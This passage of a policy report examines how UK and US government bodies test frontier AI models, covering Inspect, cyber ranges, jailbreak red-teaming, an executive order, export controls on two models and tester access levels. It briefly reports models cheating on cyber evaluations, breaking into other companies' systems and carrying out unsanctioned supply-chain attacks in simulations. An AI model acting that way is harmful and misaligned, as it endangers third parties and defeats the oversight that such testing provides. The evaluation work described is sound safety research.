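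AISI doesn't need the developer's agreement to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. It can run them on its own computers for as long as it likes. But once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model if AISI finds something alarming.

### Automated tests and Inspect

AISI tests models for dangerous skills in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and for signs that they could act autonomously in harmful ways. It also tests safeguards and studies how models influence people. Much of this work starts with automated tests, which AISI runs using Inspect, its own open-source software.

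A test in Inspect has three main parts. The first is a dataset of tasks, often with the correct answers. The second is a "solver", which sets out how the model will attempt each task. The model might answer once or work through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The third is a scorer, which marks the result by comparing it with the correct answer, running a check or using another model to grade it.

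Keeping these parts separate lets a tester run the same tasks on another company's model, or give a model better tools without rewriting the marking scheme. Inspect can also confine the model's code to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It logs every attempt, so a tester can check later whether the model solved a task properly or cheated.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new testing firms and give AISI lasting influence over how the field works. Shared software makes results easier to compare only if testers also use the same tasks, tools and computing budget, and it can't help testers who have no access to the model.

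AISI uses some of its automated tests to examine policies as well as models. In October 2026, for example, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting who may download such a tool will protect less than its makers hope. That month, *Updates on AISI's work* also included a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but further training could undo it.

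### Cyber ranges, expert attacks and human studies

Short cyber tasks usually test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a program. A real attacker has to combine many skills, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. Testers count how many steps a model completes, so they learn even from failed attacks. A model that completes an undefended range might still fail against a company whose security staff are watching.

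AISI's expert red teamers concentrate on safeguards. They look especially for universal jailbreaks and record how long each one takes to find. The time is more informative than whether a model can be broken, because they have broken every model they have tested so far.

AISI also runs studies with human participants to measure how much a model helps a person, which neither method can do. In a typical "uplift" study, one group of novices attempts a task with an AI model while another uses only the internet, and the researchers compare the results. The difference between the groups matters more than the model's own score, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger.

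The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also studied political persuasion, in experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain. It published the results in *Science* in December 2025. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but also systematically less accurate. No set of test questions could have measured the increase in persuasiveness, because it depends on whether people change their minds.

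### What AISI publishes

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its own *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had evaluated more than 30 models by then. The Trends Report, published in December 2025, made the overall trends public. AISI also publishes research papers, software, guidance for developers and some evaluations of named models.

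AISI tells developers much more than it tells the public, particularly about working attacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, but outsiders can't look up most of them to see how serious they were or whether the fixes worked. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Ministers can also receive advice that AISI never publishes, which makes November's open letter to the prime minister more notable.

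### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combines two years of test results. AISI found rapid improvement in every area it tested:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% in early 2024 | About 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
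| Success on tests of skills needed for self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, in two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |

AISI also measured cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The length of the tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2025 AISI tested the first model able to complete expert-level tasks, which normally require more than ten years' experience.

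In biology, access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence, compared with using the internet alone. They would still need materials and laboratory skill to carry out the plan. But AISI also found models up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, so they could help with some of the practical work.

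The most encouraging result is the roughly 40-fold increase in the effort required to jailbreak a model, but it compares only two models and one kind of misuse, and AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. On self-replication, models had become better at the separate skills required to copy themselves to other computers, but AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

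All these figures are now a year old, and AISI's later work raises doubts about the cyber ones. In 2026, AISI found that models do better with larger computing budgets, which suggests that some early scores were too low. AISI has also discovered cheating in its cyber evaluations, so other scores may have been too high. In its updated comparison, recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Good safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay wide access to a dangerous cyber skill by only about half a year.

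### Does having no power help?

Some people think companies cooperate with AISI because it can't punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that making AISI a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted, independent body. A laboratory that shows AISI a half-finished safeguard may get free expert help, but if AISI were a regulator, the laboratory might be giving it evidence against itself.

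AISI's record gives this argument some support. OpenAI let it attack unreleased safeguard prototypes, which a company worried about penalties might have kept to itself. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told IT Pro that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by institutions such as AISI and CAISI, along with the government agencies they work with. Her comment suggests companies get useful expertise in return for access.

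But companies gave much of this access while the government was promising a law, so they also had a reason to show that voluntary testing worked. Cooperation has also been uneven from the start. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were concerned about reports that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park. In September 2026 AISI lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked laboratories to withhold new models from it.

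A British law might not have prevented that interruption. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that they are outside the UK's jurisdiction. The UK could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company facing conflicting demands from two governments might delay its British launch.

A law would make more difference when AISI and a company disagree. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action if their safety assessments differ. At present AISI can warn the company and ministers, and ministers can apply pressure, but the company may release the model anyway.

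Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models while leaving enforcement to a separate body, such as the one the human rights committee wants. This would answer part of the Tony Blair Institute's objection, since AISI would impose no penalties. But companies would know that its findings might reach the enforcer, and might volunteer less than they do now.

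## How does the US government test frontier models?

The US government also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Unlike the UK, it has jurisdiction over most of the leading laboratories, and in June 2026 it used export controls to force two models off the market. CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department, has no such power.

### From safety to "super intelligence"

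The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It belonged to NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 2024) describes the institute's job as advancing the science of AI safety and developing tests and guidelines across a range of risks.

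Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI on 3 June 2025. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The list of CAISI's tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) does not contain the word "safety". The tasks include leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

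CAISI also gained work more related to competition between countries. It was to compare American and foreign models, look for backdoors in the foreign ones, and help guard American companies against "burdensome" regulation abroad. The last task is odd for a testing body because it gives CAISI a stake in the commercial success of some of the companies it tests.

Less changed in practice than the announcement suggested. CAISI kept testing models, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The emphasis on demonstrable risks might have left out the danger of models escaping human control, which was still mostly a prediction in 2025. That danger became much easier to demonstrate after the break-ins of summer 2026, and NIST has since announced key practices for handling incidents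 during training and evaluation.

The second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI in autumn 2026, seems to have changed only the words. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". AI developers normally use that term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies still write "AI". The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* are almost word for word the same as those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

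SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points out that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a future commerce secretary could reshape it again as easily as Lutnick did. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become director. He lost the job after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, and Chris Fall replaced him.

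### The agreements and the 40 evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and to collaborate with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

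Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the agency had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, although CAISI's task list mentions only unclassified evaluations. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security.

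Developers often give CAISI their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has also tested the safeguards themselves. SecureWorld reports that CAISI found several ways around Anthropic's safety mechanisms in earlier work with the company, and that Anthropic then patched them.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The total includes tests before and after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI saw a model early enough to affect its launch. It also doesn't show how thorough the tests were, because CAISI's one week of access to Claude Opus 4.6 and a months-long study of a downloadable Chinese model could each count as one evaluation.

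Much of what CAISI publishes concerns Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Z.ai. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July and planned to make available for download by 27 July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Neither government had any say over the release, but quick assessments like this can at least warn defenders what attackers are about to get.

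CAISI develops some of its tests with partners. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark and the first from its partnership with CAISI. The questions are realistic and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas most chemistry benchmarks ask for something plainly harmful. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

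The government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale contributed its skill in building tests, and Scale's policy chief said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of work seems sensible, but the process was slow. The benchmark appeared twenty months after Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

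In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began to consider a stronger role in testing. An early draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version, which Trump signed on 2 June, set a limit of 30 days.

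The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model".
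3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's four steps don't include public release. In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before publication as Breaking Defense (2026) described. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with those partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Testers could get much less time, even just a weekend, because the wording is "up to 30 days".

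The order also does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming, and it creates no power to delay a release or require a repair. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking. Biological and chemical testing remains under CAISI's agreements, as before.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause stops officials from treating that section as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop them from using powers they already have under other laws.

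### Which agency does what

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the most important job. Its director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The NSA also helps build the benchmark on behalf of the Secretary of War, formerly called the Secretary of Defense.

| Body | Part in testing |
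|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the benchmark and framework; its director decides which models are covered |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark and framework; leads a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmark and framework; advises the NSA on which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the benchmark, the framework and which models are covered |
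| NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework |
| CAISI, within NIST | Tests models under its own agreements with developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | No part in the order; controls exports |

The clearinghouse matters because a model that finds thousands of software flaws creates work for everyone who has to fix them. Under the order, Treasury and the other agencies coordinate the search for flaws, check them and help distribute the fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the clearinghouse's deadline as 2 July, a month before the benchmark's.

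The order gives NIST a surprisingly small role. The May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The final version added the secretary, acting "through" the director of NIST, wording that Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) identifies as a late addition. But the order doesn't require the NSA director to consult either official before deciding that a model is covered, and it never mentions CAISI. CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of commercial models, therefore has no guaranteed say in the main decision.

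The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to how much authority the order gives the NSA. It argues that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order's loose wording leaves some doubt about whether one official sets the standard, since several agencies develop the benchmark together. But the objection holds for the final decision, which the NSA director makes alone. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors and having NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

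Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training models to pass it, but also stops them from checking whether it is a good test.

### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreigners living in the US and to Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export". In practice, the ban therefore prevented Anthropic from offering the models to the public, and the company disabled them for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

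Officials were apparently worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives this account in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* and describes the action as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

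According to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic thought the order might rest on a "misunderstanding", but still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law.

This was a blunt response to a red-teaming result. Every safeguard UK AISI has tested has eventually failed, so a bypass alone can't justify withdrawing a model. Officials would also need to know how hard the bypass is to find, what it lets an attacker do, and whether a rival model already allows the same thing. The government may have had good answers to these questions, but it did not make them public.

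OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Fable and Mythos were still off the market. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

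Lutnick ended the restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told the company it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). A week later the administration allowed OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

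The testing framework came later. On 3 August, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finished it, a few days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the tests. Companies were to take part voluntarily and by invitation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration has not published the framework.

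### Voluntary testing or licensing in practice?

The administration describes company participation as voluntary. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman who, when Trump signed the order, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The text supports her, since developers "would be able to" ask for a ruling and offer access, and the order has no penalty for those who do neither.

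Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, disagrees. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system whose rules nobody outside it could read. He left open basic questions, such as which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI's temporary loss of early access in September had already raised the last question.

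Conner had set out the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government now sets a standard for models, influences who gets them first, and has decided when two companies could offer them to the public. Congress never explicitly authorized such a system. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic threaten every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later was not really voluntary.

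Conner also fears abuse. A president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give a favoured political party early access as a trusted partner, all in secret. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which makes this less far-fetched. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that nobody outside the government can tell.

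Some people on the right reached a similar conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had created a preapproval system that was voluntary in name only, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it.

The order's legal limits are the best argument against calling it licensing. A Just Security analysis argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without citing an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or getting a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly block any attempt. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* faults the order for doing too little. It argues that the order builds the hardest part of a mandatory system, a benchmark that can detect when a model becomes dangerous, but doesn't use it.

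The two sides disagree partly because those who call the system voluntary are describing the order, while those who call it licensing are describing what officials did in the same month. Lutnick's letter shows that for 18 days Anthropic needed a government licence to supply two models to foreigners. That requirement came from export law, so section 3(c) did not affect it. OpenAI faced no formal requirement. Informal pressure can achieve what a permit rule could not, because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge in court.

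"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of those weeks in June and July, though it's harder to say whether it fits what has happened since August. Companies have continued to release powerful models, but outsiders can't tell which of them went through the framework, how long the government had them, or whether officials asked for changes. Without those details, outsiders can't easily distinguish a smoothly working voluntary scheme from a coercive one. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had criticized a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and an unpublished framework does little to address that criticism.

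The government could publish the rules while keeping the tests secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep their red-teaming benchmarks classified but add a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether a review applies to them. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June. It would be more openly coercive than the present system, but a company could see the rules and appeal a decision.

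### One central red team or several?

The US has no single government red team. CAISI comes closest for commercial models, because it holds the agreements with developers and Lutnick made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. For cyber capabilities, the NSA now makes the final decision on which models need special handling. The Bureau of Industry and Security held the power that took models off the market, though it has no testing role under the order.

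Some of this division is reasonable. The NSA knows more than NIST about how states attack networks, and much of that knowledge is secret. CAISI can publish its methods and work with scientists who have no security clearance. It is asking for public comments on draft guidance for uplift studies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* argues that better testing depends on sustained cooperation among industry, government and research institutions, which would be difficult if all the work were classified.

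The overlap is mainly in cyber testing. CAISI evaluates cyber capabilities under its own agreements, and the order sets up a second process for the same models and danger. SecureWorld noted in May, when the order was still a proposal, that nobody had defined how a new review would interact with CAISI's agreements. The signed order doesn't settle this. It says developers can "engage the Federal Government", but it doesn't specify which office they should contact or whether CAISI's results count towards the NSA's decision. The unpublished framework may answer both questions. If it doesn't, a company could give the same model to two sets of testers and get different answers.

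Overlap can be useful, since a second team may find what the first one missed, but only if the teams compare results and know who is responsible for acting on them. In June, the agency that took the most drastic action did so without publishing evidence, and the company affected said it hadn't seen a detailed case either. Even if testing elsewhere in the government had been very good, outsiders could not have known whether the decision was based on it.

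In June 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's leading body for evaluating frontier models, including how far they can speed up their own improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposal, which would also write several state AI laws into federal law and then override the states. A company has obvious reasons to prefer one familiar federal tester to several agencies and fifty state governments. Giving CAISI the lead still has merit, because it already has the agreements and the experience.

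The White House has so far added new arrangements without merging the old ones. The most recent is the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Bills before Congress would change more. One of them, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require security testing and independent audits of frontier systems. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can reorganise CAISI and a president can rewrite the order, and either could happen between one model's release and the next.

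## How much of a model do testers see, and when?

Two testers with "pre-deployment access" to the same model can learn very different things about it. One may send questions to a nearly finished product for three days, while another may spend a month with a version that never refuses requests, read its reasoning, and check the results against the developer's own.

Testers' access is easier to compare when divided into four parts: how deeply they can see into the model, how long they have before release, what supporting information they get, and how freely they can choose the tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates depth, time and information. Adan and colleagues add the choice of tests, which they call design authority.

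| | Depth | Time before release | Supporting information | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teams | Everything, including the weights | From early in training | Whatever the company records | Free, within the company's priorities |
| Contracted and invited testers | Outputs; sometimes the reasoning, early checkpoints or a version without safeguards | Usually six days to two weeks; four weeks for GPT-5 | Usually little | Own methods, within an agreed scope |
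| Embedded evaluators | Selected models with their reasoning, including some internal-only ones | A few weeks to open-ended, often not tied to a release | Training records, internal evaluations, conversations with staff | Own methods, within an assigned area |
| AISI | Outputs; sometimes the reasoning, versions without safeguards and unreleased filters | Three working days for Claude Opus 4.6; May to August 2025 for work on OpenAI's safeguards | Design and known weaknesses of some safeguards | Own tests, on terms the developer accepts |
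| CAISI | Outputs, often with safeguards reduced or removed; some filters | One week for Claude Opus 4.6 | Design and known weaknesses of some safeguards | Own tests, mainly on national security |

The rows for outsiders are based on a few cases that developers or testers have disclosed. The two government institutes look similar partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have given them similar access. Charnock and colleagues report that both institutes received several versions of the companies' safety filters, along with content policies, documented vulnerabilities and the scores the filters gave.

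### What depth adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for showing outside testers more than a model's answers. A tester with black-box access can only try inputs, and only a tiny share of the possible ones. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour) and jailbreaks.

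A tester with access to a model's internals can calculate, rather than guess, which inputs are likely to make it fail. The tester can also train a copy of the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden, or search its activations for patterns associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments in which attacks on a model's internals exposed harmful behaviour that questioning alone had not revealed.

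Even a small step beyond text can help. Suppose a model would give one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only text needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at all. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each next word can multiply those probabilities along the answer and get the rate almost immediately. (This works only for an answer the tester can write down in advance, and less neatly for models that reason at length first.)

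*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It favors black-box tests because they are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice, and carry less risk than deeper access. This doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

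Charnock and colleagues turn these ideas into three access levels. The lowest gives testers black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. The middle level adds the probabilities and the right to train the model further on the tester's own data. The highest gives access to all the model's internals. They thought frontier companies could clearly provide the middle level, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's new assignment to study the internal workings of OpenAI's models may come close to that.

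The labels need some care, because Charnock and colleagues count even visible reasoning as black-box access, while others call it grey-box.

### What a tester can miss in a week

Outside tests are usually short. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far below even the lowest of the three access levels.

Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate a model's capabilities. They usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build the tools a model needs for a task, or repeat tests that went wrong.

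Most of these shortcuts lower the score. A model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks will score only 35% if the tester's software breaks on three tasks in ten, whatever their difficulty. A tester with a month would probably read the records, notice the fault and run the tasks again, but one with three days may report the 35%, and the model will then pass if the developer's warning threshold is 40%.

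Rushed testing can also produce false alarms, because testers have less time to check a surprising result. But a broken tool or a badly written prompt can easily hide an ability, whereas it's harder for a model to complete a difficult task by accident, with cheating the main exception.

The European code's allowance of 20 business days is modest, but when Charnock and colleagues wrote, no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more. Some embedded assessments now last longer, though most of them do not test a model that is about to launch.

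Giving testers more time means the developer has to supervise them for longer and may have to postpone a launch. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the testers describe a version nobody will use. Better access of other kinds can make up for some lost time, since testers who see the probabilities need fewer attempts, and those with good documentation don't have to work out the set-up for themselves. But it can't make up for everything, since even a tester with the full training data would struggle to find a backdoor by asking questions.

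### What the developer tells the testers

It helps testers to know about the training data, the company's deployment plans, the model's safeguards and the company's own test results. For instance, if a model won't answer a dangerous question, testers may find in the developer's standing instructions that it was instructed not to. Without those instructions, they might conclude that it couldn't.

The developer's own results can show testers where to look and whether their findings match the developer's. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This was better than nothing, but it didn't let METR check how OpenAI had run its tests. Full reports and transcripts would allow that check, but they may contain details about particular pathogens or weak points in the safeguards, so a leak would do more damage.

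*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) quotes "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" as a description of a review limited to what the developer chooses to show.

### Who chooses the tests

Adan and colleagues divide design authority into framework authority and content authority. Framework authority means setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score and analyse the results. Content authority means supplying tasks or data within rules someone else set. A biologist whom a laboratory hires to write hard questions has only content authority if the laboratory decides which score is worrying.

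AISI and CAISI bring their own tests, but how freely they can use them depends on the other kinds of access. For example, an institute can't test whether a little extra training would undo a model's safeguards unless the developer permits that training.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write a plan before they start, setting out the question, the exact version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need. They would then record and justify every change. This seems to take little effort, and it seems useful because readers could see whether the tester chose to leave something out or the developer refused to allow it.

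### When Washington asked to go first

In September 2026 AISI found out how easily it could lose access to new models. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog* (Koopman, 2026), published in City AM, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted American systems to be secure before allies got the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

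*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico broke the story on 24 September and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request fitted a wider pattern. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from the same two developers.

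Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. It said only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

That month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model. He said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

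The Astra test suggests that a rule letting the US test first doesn't have to exclude AISI, but such a rule does reduce AISI's testing time. If the developer has fixed a launch date, every day that US agencies spend on the model leaves one day fewer for the British test, and the US executive order allows those agencies up to 30 days.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the request became public.

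It is less clear what UK AISI received afterwards. The reversal allowed developers to share models but did not require them to, and The Straits Times names no model that AISI got as a result. AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the interruption. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI already had access to Astra, so the evaluation doesn't show whether it received any new models.

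The British government may not clear this up. In January, a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested.

### Voluntary or compulsory access?

Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Testers can use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its design, such as its size. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Laboratory staff also have to set up the testers' access, often just before a launch.

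Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. Testers can work on the company's premises, or through a remote interface so that the weights never leave its servers. The company can set testers' accounts to expire automatically and log everything they do. One employee can handle their requests, which would save time.

Much of this comes from practice in other industries, and it is more convincing for the middle level of access than for full access to the internals, where one serious leak could be impossible to reverse. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside tests. Those tests have mostly involved shallow access, so they don't show that the same is true of deeper access.

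A law compelling access would give testers a minimum that a company or a foreign government couldn't withdraw at will, at least where the law applies. But companies may then show testers only what the law requires. OpenAI voluntarily showed AISI unfinished safeguards, and it's hard to imagine a statute that would have required that.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to settle disputes in which neither side decides alone. The evaluator would say what it needs, and a public oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets online platforms propose alternatives when researchers request data. Under the proposal, evaluators who mishandled secrets would lose their licence.

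They would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so that a company would gain nothing by withholding material. Testers could adopt this rule now. Apollo did something similar when it declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 after getting too little time.

The laws passed so far do little about timing. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the proposed FRONTIER AI Act in Congress would require assessments every six months, but a developer could release several models between reviews. California's law of September 2026 sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations, but developers don't have to use one.

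### Models at work before their release

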